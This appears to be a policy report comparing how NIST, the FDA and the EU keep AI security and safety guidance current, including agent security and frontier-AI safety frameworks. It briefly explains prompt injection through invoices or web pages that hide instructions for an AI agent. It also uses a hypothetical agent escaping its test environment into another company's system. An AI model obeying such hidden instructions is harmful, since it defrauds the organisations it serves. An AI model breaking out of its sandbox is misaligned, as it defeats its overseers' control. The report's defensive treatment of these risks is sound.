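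The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to protect the organisation, and "Thwart" covers preparing for attackers who use AI. For each of the framework's outcomes, the profile suggests what it means in each area. For the outcome on identities, "Secure" includes giving an AI system its own credentials, so that the organisation can trace what the system did. Under "Defend", AI might spot unusual logins that older rules would miss. Under "Thwart", the drafters thought ordinary security practice would be enough, but they still gave the outcome a high priority because AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of credentials.

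### What happened to the comments

NIST received more than 1,400 comments and held a second workshop on 14 January 2026. It then arranged three online working sessions, on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May. Before a session, it published a discussion essay that summarised the comments on a topic, listed several possible responses and identified the one NIST preferred.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the April session, dealt mainly with priorities. NIST had ranked each outcome from 1 to 3 in each focus area of the preliminary draft, and commenters found the ranking unclear. NIST proposed four responses, including clearer definitions and a fourth level, but preferred to drop the rankings altogether. Hospitals and shops have different priorities, and a company that uses two profiles could find that they rank the same outcome differently. NIST also worried that, because AI changes quickly,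 a fixed ranking "could date the Profile".

Without the rankings, the profile would stay accurate for longer, but partly because it would offer less advice. NIST acknowledges in the same essay that priorities help an organisation with limited resources decide what to do first. A small company with one security employee probably needs that help more than a bank does.

Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the drafters had used wherever AI raised no new issue. Readers in regulated industries could take "standard" to include their legal requirements, and other commenters thought the phrase hid real differences between AI and older software. NIST proposed to write instead that the drafters had found no considerations specific to AI. The wording affects anyone who later reads the profile in an audit or a contract.

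### Agents in the profile

The draft's treatment of agents drew criticism within a day. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the software security company AppOmni, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it lacked guidance for complex systems in which one AI directs another. AppOmni may have a commercial interest in such criticism, but many commenters raised the same subject. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the session of 5 May, concluded that the profile "requires further revision to address Agentic AI considerations".

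NIST considered covering AI agents in a separate section of the profile, under every outcome, or only under the outcomes they affect most. It preferred the last option, arguing that a separate section could be hard to connect to the rest of the profile and that covering agents everywhere would give them too much weight relative to other kinds of AI. This option also keeps the profile's structure, which most commenters liked.

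Spreading the advice on agents through the framework suits organisations that already run their security programmes on it, since they will find the advice where they expect it. A start-up installing its first agent would have to collect that advice from across a long document, and might be better off with a separate section. NIST could meet both needs with an index like the one for attacks on agents in the November draft of its attack taxonomy.

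The essay also lists thirty topics on agents, grouped under the framework's six functions, as possible material for the profile. They would apply readily to an agent that pays invoices. Under Govern, the company would set transaction limits. Under Identify, it would list the tools the agent can reach, such as email and the bank's payment system. Under Protect, it would give the agent its own short-lived credentials and treat every incoming invoice as untrusted, because a fraudster could hide instructions in one, a technique called prompt injection. Detect covers logs of the agent's actions and alerts for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden run of payments to new suppliers. Respond covers plans for quickly disabling the agent, and Recover covers tests of its behaviour before it resumes payments.

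Much of this matches the OCC's framework for bank examiners. It is mildly reassuring that the two agencies give similar advice on systems that few organisations have run for long, though they may have consulted the same specialists.

NIST accepted further comments on the essays until 15 May and planned to finish the initial public draft after that. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that NIST expected to publish it in 2026. In mid-November the project's website, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name stands for Super Intelligence, the government's term for AI. In the roadmap NIST showed in May, a third workshop and perhaps a second public draft follow the initial one, so the final profile will probably not appear until well into 2027, which would be more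 than two years after the concept paper.

### Overlays for security controls

The profile describes outcomes, but an organisation also has to decide which safeguards to install. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has more than a thousand entries on topics such as access rights and staff training, and federal agencies choose their controls from it. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one use. Its drafters select the relevant controls, change or add to them where the risks differ, and fill in details the catalogue leaves open. NIST says organisations may ignore the overlays or use only the parts that suit them.

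In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for five uses of AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes them: generative AI assistants, predictive AI such as software that screens job applications, single agents, groups of agents that work together, and AI development.

The drafters describe a use, assess its risks, choose and adapt controls to manage them, and then look for risks that the existing controls do not cover. This last step may find the most gaps for agents, because SP 800-53 was written mostly with people and conventional software in mind. Ordinary access controls will not catch an agent that holds valid credentials and stays within its permissions but does something harmful because a web page contained a hidden instruction.

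NIST plans to publish the overlays as a general volume on method, IR 8605, and four companion parts. IR 8605A will cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C secure development and 8605D agents.

NIST's timetable for the overlays has slipped. It first aimed to release a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published only an annotated outline of the general volume and the part on predictive AI (NIST, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). In May it was still drafting both and gave the period for the series as "2026 - early 2027". As of 2 December 2026, the January outline was still the latest text available on the project's page (NIST, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*), and the only later news there was the project's change of name.

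Starting with predictive AI makes sense, because organisations have used it for years and the drafters can test their method on familiar risks. It also leaves guidance on agents until later, as the bank regulators did in April.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial AI systems and is the industry's main contact in the US government, also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans to help industry develop standards for agents, support open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and fund research on agents' security and identity. The initiative's goals include wide adoption of agents and American dominance of the technology, as well as security.

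Industry is to develop the standards. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to inform the companies' work. NIST has a smaller role here than in the profile, which it writes itself.

So far the initiative has mostly gathered information. In January, shortly before the launch, CAISI asked the public about threats to agents and ways to measure and reduce them, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 500 responses. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted just over 80 substantive ones. The totals that agencies announce can therefore overstate how much useful evidence they receive, and the same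 may be true of the 1,400 comments on the profile.

In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about security hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. CAISI will use the responses for the overlay on agents.

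A related NIST project covers agents' identities. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the company's records will list the agent's actions as the employee's, and nobody can later prove who was responsible. NIST published a concept paper on the problem and took comments until 2 April. The project's staff want to show how a company can give an agent its own identity, limit its rights, link it to the person it acts for and record its actions. They plan to use existing standards where they can, such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user in another program without the user's password. CAISI also planned meetings from April on what stops healthcare, finance and education organisations from adopting agents.

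### How NIST settles the wording

NIST uses much the same method for the profile and the overlays. It opens a mailing list or an online discussion group, publishes an early outline, holds meetings and then issues drafts for comment. The overlays have a public Slack channel where members can talk to the NIST staff in charge and help develop the text. Journalists may attend the profile's working sessions if they identify themselves.

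At the May session, NIST ran anonymous polls on questions such as which three topics on agents mattered most under each function, but participants do not vote on the text. Staff considered the poll results along with the written comments, though they had already marked their preferred options in the essays. They wrote that the community's input would "help validate our proposed direction", which suggests they expected it to confirm their choices more often than change them.

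Comments change NIST's drafts. In response to them, the agency proposed dropping its own ranking of priorities and expanding the material on agents. It also published the options it did not favour and its reasons, which is more than the OCC did for its framework. Unlike the firms in Singapore's MindForge consortium, members of NIST's community of interest give advice but do not draft the text.

The community resembles a standing working group, since its members stay involved from one draft to the next. But NIST has not committed to revising the profile after the final version. The last item on the roadmap is "Additional Guidance (TBD)", and NIST gives no date for reviewing the text, so the profile may or may not be updated once its long drafting process ends.

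### Too slow for agents?

In remarks that longform.social reposted, Gary Phipps of the security start-up Helmet Security predicted that "anything NIST comes up with will likely not emerge fast enough". He pointed out that NIST took roughly two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, while generative AI spread through companies. He complained that NIST was offering "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening" for agents.

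Helmet sells security for agents, so it gains if companies buy protection before NIST publishes, but the dates support the complaint. The profile and the overlays are both behind, or nearly behind, the schedules NIST first hoped for, and the overlay on agents may not appear until 2027. Helmet and NIST are closer on what companies should do. In an opinion piece for the trade publication SC Media, Phipps advised companies to make every action of an agent visible, watch for actions that look legitimate but have a bad purpose, and prepare for incidents that involve agents. NIST's thirty topics include much the same measures.

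Defenders of NIST's approach usually argue that open comment makes its documents trusted. NIST cannot require anyone outside the federal government to follow its guidance, so it depends on companies choosing to. They are more likely to adopt a text if they had a chance to criticise it and can see that a competitor didn't write it. Open comment can also improve the text. Within six weeks of the draft's release, commenters identified the weakness on agents, which a small drafting team had missed or thought less important.

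But the comment periods account for only a small part of the delay. NIST gave the public 45 days to comment on the preliminary draft, then took three months to analyse the replies and prepare the working sessions. Six months after the last deadline, in May, it was still reviewing comments. Another NIST project moved at a similar pace. The agency held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, on 14 May 2026 and announced the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on 2 November. The report mostly records participants' views, but its next steps include an update to NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

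NIST could therefore save time and still keep the process open to outsiders, for example by hiring more people to handle comments or by publishing the material on agents before the rest of the profile. For now, much of its practical advice on agents is in a discussion paper that it wrote for a three-hour Zoom meeting.

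## How do medical device regulators keep their guidance current?

The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them in the United States, and it must follow a written procedure when it changes its guidance. The procedure has a slow route, in which the agency takes public comment before a text takes effect, and a fast route that skips that step. The agency has used both routes for its guidance on medical device cybersecurity. It kept one final version for almost nine years, then replaced the text three times between September 2023 and February 2026.

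### The slow route and the fast route

The FDA's good guidance practices regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 guidance breaks new ground, makes more than minor changes, or deals with complex or controversial matters, so the FDA normally publishes it in draft for public comment. Level 2 covers everything else, mainly existing practices and minor changes.

After taking comments on a Level 1 draft, the FDA can publish a second draft and take comments again. For Level 2 guidance, the agency posts the text online, usually applies it immediately, and invites comments afterwards.

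Because the agency chooses the level, it also decides whether outsiders can object before a change takes effect. On 6 January 2026, its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) used Level 2 to revise two guidance documents, one on software that helps doctors make clinical decisions and one on general wellness products such as fitness trackers. Stowe argues in *Regulatory must reads* that these changes were substantial. The first revision narrowed the range of decision software that the FDA regulates as a device. The second let companies sell wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose for general wellness without prior review. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was "to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

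Stowe works for the testing company Eurofins, which sells advice on regulatory changes. The objection is still consistent with the regulation, because a change that frees a group of products from review is hard to call minor. But Stowe goes too far in suggesting that the new approach nearly rules out Level 1 guidance, since the FDA still plans to issue several important documents at that level.

Anyone who thinks an FDA employee has ignored the procedure can complain to the employee's supervisor, then to more senior managers, and finally to the agency's ombudsman. The regulation provides no appeal outside the agency.

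Members of the public can ask the FDA to revise its guidance at any time, but the agency has no deadline for deciding. A request should explain why the guidance needs to change, and the FDA revises the text "when appropriate". In its current cybersecurity guidance, the agency warns that it may not act on comments until the next revision.

The FDA also publishes a list of possible guidance topics each year. Its device center, CDRH, divides its own list into an A-list of priorities and a B-list of guidance it will issue if resources permit. CDRH asks for comments on old guidance too. RAPS (2023), the professional society for regulatory staff, reported in October that the center was reviewing final guidance from 1984, 1994, 2004 and 2014. A ten-year review is of little use in cybersecurity, where the FDA had already replaced its 2014 guidance two weeks before the report.

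### One document from 2014 to 2026

The cybersecurity guidance describes the security information that manufacturers should include when they ask the FDA for permission to sell a device. For example, the manufacturer of an insulin pump that takes instructions from a phone would explain how the pump checks that an instruction comes from the patient's phone, because an attacker who could send a false instruction might cause an overdose.

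The FDA issued *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* as a draft in June 2013 and in final form on 2 October 2014. In 2016 it added separate guidance on the security of devices already on sale. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospital systems and medical devices around the world. Researchers also found flaws, known as URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, in components that many kinds of devices shared.

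In October 2018 the FDA published a draft update that asked manufacturers for a "cybersecurity bill of materials", a list of the hardware and software components in a device. A hospital that hears of a flaw in a common component can use the list to check which of its devices contain it. The request was a major sticking point for manufacturers, according to RAPS's *Third time's the charm*. In April 2022 the FDA replaced that draft with a new one that asked only for a software bill of materials. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FDA Issues Draft Cybersecurity Guidance for Medical Devices* (2022), the new draft also drew on public meetings and the recommendations of a health industry task force.

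The industry won a real concession, but hospitals kept much of the benefit because URGENT/11 and SweynTooth were both software flaws. Redrafting the guidance also took three and a half years, and the 2014 version remained the final guidance during that time.

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act before the FDA had finished its guidance, through a spending law that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell one must submit its plans for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials. Four years earlier, manufacturers had resisted a recommendation to supply a broader version of that list.

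The FDA already had some power over the safety of devices, and Congress wrote that the section did not affect that authority, which may include the devices' cybersecurity. But the law left much less room to argue about whether the agency could demand these documents. JD Supra describes the law as a move from urging manufacturers to act, through non-binding guidance, to requiring it, which slightly oversimplifies the change.

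According to Greenlight Guru's *Omnibus Act Impact on Medical Device Cybersecurity*, the law also required the FDA to review and update its 2014 guidance within two years, and periodically after that, in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The FDA published the replacement nine months later, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023). In response to comments on the 2022 draft, it clarified how much documentation it wanted and brought the text closer to industry best practice. It also clarified that security controls should not be intended to stop users from accessing their own device's data.

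In March 2024 the FDA issued another draft, on how to comply with section 524B, and it published the final version in June 2025. The latest edition, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), followed on 3 February 2026, the day after new quality management rules for device makers took effect. Those rules incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026), the FDA replaced references to the old rules and removed a long passage about them. It issued the update as Level 2 guidance, which looks right because the agency had already found the new rules substantially similar to the old ones.

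| Date | Version | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Final, after a draft in June 2013 | First edition |
| October 2018 | Draft, never finalised | Newer threats |
| April 2022 | New draft | Comments on the 2018 draft, and growing threats |
| September 2023 | Final | Comments on the 2022 draft, and the new law |
| March 2024 | Draft | Section 524B |
| June 2025 | Final | Section 524B |
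| February 2026 | Level 2 revision | New quality management rules |

The FDA updated its cybersecurity guidance faster when a legal change had a set date. It adapted the guidance to the new quality rules within a day of their taking effect, but more than six years passed between WannaCry and the next final edition. Britain's money-laundering guidance follows the same pattern. The 2022 law may have done more to speed up the FDA's 2023 edition than to prompt it, since the agency had already published a draft.

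### The groups that advise, contribute or decide

FDA staff take part in several lasting groups with industry, though the agency writes its guidance itself. Collaborative communities are continuing forums where companies, patients, doctors, researchers and officials work on a shared problem with devices. An outside organisation convenes each one. FDA's *Collaborative Communities* explains that the agency doesn't establish, manage or control them and decides case by case whether to join. It may consider whether a community has a convener, a governance structure, a plan for measuring success and a way to keep going.

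FDA slides (2022) contrast collaborative communities with task forces. A community can last indefinitely, should include all interested parties, and gives them an equal voice in decisions. CDRH, the FDA's device center, aimed to have at least ten new communities by the end of 2020. TechNation later reported that the FDA was a member of 14. The list in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA participates in new 'collaborative communities'* includes groups on heart valves, wound care, pathology and AI.

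These communities may not act as advisers to the FDA. Gottlieb, then the agency's commissioner, said they were not intended to advise CDRH, although it could adopt any of their solutions that served public health and were consistent with the law. This restriction probably means the federal rules on balanced advisory committees do not apply to them. A community could spend years developing a good method for testing AI devices, and the FDA would be free to ignore it.

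The health sector's joint cybersecurity working group comes closer to maintaining guidance. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry-led body, runs the group. The group's members include hospitals, device makers and insurers, and government agencies also take part. It published the *Medical Device and Health IT Joint Security Plan*, a voluntary guide to building security into products, in January 2019 and a second version in March 2024. The FDA's own guidance, which manufacturers have strong reasons to follow, makes minor use of the second version by adapting its definition of decommissioning a device.

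In the European Union, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a standing group of national authorities, issues the guidance. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 created the group, and each country appoints experts to it for renewable three-year terms. A European Commission official chairs the group without a vote. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority, and those who disagree can have their position and reasons recorded. Organisations that represent manufacturers, health professionals, patients and consumers may attend the group's subgroups only as observers.

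The MDCG issued guidance on device cybersecurity in December 2019 and revised it in July 2020, while the FDA's 2018 draft was still pending. In June 2025 the MDCG published guidance on how the AI Act and the device rules fit together, written with the board of national representatives that coordinates the Act. Unlike people who comment on an FDA draft, MDCG members continue to maintain the guidance they publish. Companies can give input on the text but cannot vote on it.

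### Approving a change before it happens

A manufacturer can improve an AI device by training its model on more data, but a significant change may require a new submission to the FDA. According to Healthcare Dive, AI devices were therefore "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, along with the tests each must pass, so that the FDA can approve them in advance.

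Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists look at those images first. The software finds 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 88% of the other images. The company expects to retrain it on more X-rays and make it work with a second manufacturer's machines.

The company's plan has three parts. The first describes the two changes precisely and confirms that the software will still do the same job for the same kinds of patients. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers where new images will come from, who will label them, how the company will keep test images out of the training data, and how it will release an update or withdraw a bad one. Under the protocol, a retrained version must do at least as well as the original on both measures, and must meet the same standard on images from the second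 manufacturer's machines before the company supports those machines. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the two together.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If it authorises both, the company can later make either change without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

A year later, the company retrains the software. The new version finds 93% of collapsed lungs but clears only 85% of the other images. It fails the second measure, so the company cannot release it under the plan, even though it would catch more sick patients. The company could ask the FDA to approve that trade-off or train another version. If the next one finds 92% and clears 89%, the company records the results, tells its customers what changed, releases the update and monitors it. Software that also detected pneumonia would have a new purpose, so the company would have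 to go back to the FDA.

The protocol should also limit how often the company reuses test images, because if it tests many versions on the same images, a version may eventually pass by luck.

The FDA began using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) before it had detailed rules for them. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first ones appeared in 2020. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA published its guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024 and issued a new version on 18 August 2025. Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* describes the 2024 version as final, while National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes it as initial guidance and the 2025 version as final.

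### What guidance writers could borrow

Guidance writers could also agree in advance on some changes and the conditions for making them. For instance, bank regulators might advise that an employee should approve every payment an AI agent makes. They could add that monitoring would be enough for small payments once a set number of banks had reported a year of error rates below a stated level. They could agree to return to the original advice if an agent caused losses above a certain size.

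The FDA's two levels of guidance would suit this arrangement. The agency could take comments on the conditions as Level 1 guidance, then make each change as a Level 2 revision once somebody showed that its condition had been met. The public could still comment, but only once for several changes. The drafters would set the thresholds before they knew which companies would gain from them, and nobody could delay a revision by disputing whether enough had changed to justify one.

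The analogy has limits because a device maker plans its own changes, while guidance writers mostly react to changes that other people make. Nobody drafting cybersecurity guidance in 2014 could have written a useful condition for WannaCry. A change control plan covers only what its author can foresee, so a working group would still need an ordinary way to revise its guidance.

Changes to guidance are also harder to test than changes to device software. The X-ray company can compare two versions of its software on the same images, but a regulator can't try two versions of its guidance on the same banks. It would have to rely on reports from companies, which may have reasons to report few errors. A device update affects the customers of one product, while a change in guidance can require thousands of organisations to alter their controls, so they would need notice even of a change they expected.

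The plan also depends on an outside approver, since the company writes it and the FDA judges it. A group of companies that set its own conditions and then decided whether it had met them would lack that check. The regulator could provide it for a joint group, much as the Treasury approves the JMLSG's text.

### Guidance on AI devices in late 2026

Besides the change control plans, the FDA's main text on AI is its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers the product's whole life and the evidence a manufacturer should submit. The agency issued the draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the final version is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, along with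 a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

No regulated medical device on the market uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, which also reports that consumer tools based on the technology are multiplying. Guidance could therefore arrive before the first approved product, but many people may already be using products that the FDA does not review for answers to health questions.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Asking for comments this early lets outsiders influence the basic approach before the agency has a text to defend, but it also adds a stage to the process.

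The paper has 26 questions, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), a post on the FDA Law Blog. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The second is how serious the consequences would be if its output were wrong. Software that explains a hospital letter to a patient would probably rank low on both, and software that changed a patient's insulin dose unsupervised would rank high. The OCC's risk tiers for banks depend on much the same factors.

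To test these devices, the FDA is considering a method based on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmarks, which are standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in conditions closer to practice, for example by running it alongside clinicians without letting it affect care. After approval, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians check samples of the device's output.

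The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set requirements for software whose output varies, which they must do before they can decide what counts as a pass.

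Generative AI also makes change control plans harder to use. Many generative AI devices will probably run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company built and may update on its own schedule. The X-ray company in the earlier example decides when its software changes, but a device maker that uses another company's model may not. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that CDRH asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. CDRH also asked about a voluntary scheme in which model developers would file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to refer to in their own submissions. The scheme would help the agency examine a model, but the device maker would still need to learn of an update in time to test it.

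CDRH asked separately about agentic systems, including their use of outside tools, their long chains of actions and the reduced chance for people to step in. Such a device could order a test, read the result and change a prescription, and an early mistake could affect every later step. The FDA has not yet published guidance on how manufacturers should test for that risk.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies, Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The letter also draws on a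 roundtable the Chamber held in July, the month before the paper came out, with FDA officials among the guests. The letter is in the public docket, but it is harder for outsiders to find out what companies and officials discussed at the roundtable.

The FDA also has a standing Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives CDRH outside expert advice in public meetings. It first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices throughout their life cycle, and met again a year later to consider AI devices for mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, experts at the second meeting wanted the FDA to distinguish products that people buy for themselves from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees, and to draw a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products. About two months later, the FDA revised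 its wellness guidance through the Level 2 route, without inviting comments first.

The committee advises but does not draft or maintain guidance, and it has met about once a year. The discussion paper on generative AI came 21 months after the committee's first meeting on the subject, and the FDA plans to publish draft guidance by the end of September 2027. The draft on AI-enabled software has been out for 23 months without being finalized. If the generative AI draft takes as long, manufacturers may not have final guidance until 2029.

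## What comparable arrangements exist for the companies that build frontier AI?

Banks and hospitals mostly buy their AI from other companies, and only a few developers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two arrangements for these developers resemble those in finance, cybersecurity and medical devices: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The Code is detailed and the EU has promised to review it, but the group of companies that meets to discuss it has no stated role in revising it. The Accord is two pages long, and its signatories still have to work out most of the detail.

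### Independent drafters

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The European Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, whose members commented on the text. The companies that would have to follow the Code could also discuss it with the drafters in separate workshops, which began on 23 October 2024, as the Commission announced in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The experts published three drafts and revised the text after each round of comments.

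Firms wrote the handbooks in Singapore's MindForge project, and NIST writes its own profile in the United States. The EU instead chose drafters who worked for neither the regulator nor the developers. This made it harder for either side to dictate the wording, but it also left the drafters with no continuing role once they had finished.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the Code, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Nine of the thirteen experts wrote that chapter, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake.

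### What the safety chapter requires

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each company writes its own safety and security framework and keeps it up to date. For example, a developer worried that its models could help criminals break into computer networks might define three tiers of risk: a model that explains known attacks, one that makes a skilled attacker much faster, and one that can break into a well-defended network without help.

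The developer's framework would describe the safeguards required at each tier and name the people responsible for them. It would also estimate when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

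The company must reassess its framework at least every twelve months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company hasn't been following it. For example, if one of its agents gets out of a test environment and enters another company's system, and that near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the company can't wait until the twelve months are up. The reassessment must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next twelve months.

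Whenever the company changes its framework, it must add a version number, the date, and a changelog that explains what changed and why. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it.

These are clearer rules for updating a document than the OCC or MAS has set for its own AI guidance. But they apply to the companies' frameworks, which can change while the Code itself stays the same, much as NIST cites catalogues that change quickly in a profile that changes slowly. The company also decides whether it has grounds for an early reassessment, and it only has to notify the AI Office of the result. A device maker with a change control plan, by contrast, needs the FDA to authorise the plan first.

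The experts also wrote into the Code that a company's framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", so the requirement can become stricter as safety methods improve, without anyone redrafting the text. But the developers themselves produce much of the state of the art. If they all neglect a safeguard, the AI Office has less basis for requiring it. Judge Hand saw the same problem with tugboat owners and their radios.

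### Who maintains the Code

The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter published a statement alongside the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years, in a lighter process than the original nine months of drafting. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates in very rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews.

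According to the statement, the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and urgent deadlines took up their time, so following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". The drafters wanted a unit for that purpose and backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates and approaches candidates directly.

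The Commission adopted part of this advice. Its *General FAQ* commits it to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Commission may propose a streamlined process, and it can issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. The FAQ does not provide for emergency updates. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offered the July 2025 text and mentioned no revision.

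Revising the Code will also depend on the companies that signed it. The Commission will share any update with them and invite them to sign it, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. By contrast, when the FDA replaces its cybersecurity guidance, the new edition is the current one for every manufacturer, whether or not they agree with it. The AI Office has to write an update that the companies will accept, or some may stay on the old version while others move to the new one.

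The Code could also go out of date because of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The drafters wrote the safety chapter assuming that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find a better measure. A company with a few dozen employees would struggle to follow a chapter written for companies the size of Google.

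### The signatory taskforce

The companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its members have kept meeting since the Code was published, so it works more like a standing group than a task force. It has written rules of procedure and is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. In September the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

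The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The AI Office explained how developers could study the way people use a model after release and use the results in their risk assessments. It also covered what developers must tell copyright holders about the web crawlers that collect training data.

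The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in the companies' frameworks. A developer might use such a clause to justify going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released an unsafe one. The AI Office told the signatories they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

This work is useful, and it's probably where the meaning of the Code will change most between reviews. If the AI Office tells every major developer how it reads a clause, developers have reason to adjust their frameworks without waiting for a new text. But a company that joins later, or a researcher outside the room, can't rely on an oral explanation. The AI Office would have to publish such advice as guidance for it to work as an update. CADE's account of the July meeting describes presentations and discussions but mentions no agreed document.

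### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's obligations for these developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In a serious case it could have a model withdrawn from the market. For models on sale before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

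The European Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as its first tool and plans to continue or intensify them, keeping formal powers such as fines for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will influence whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

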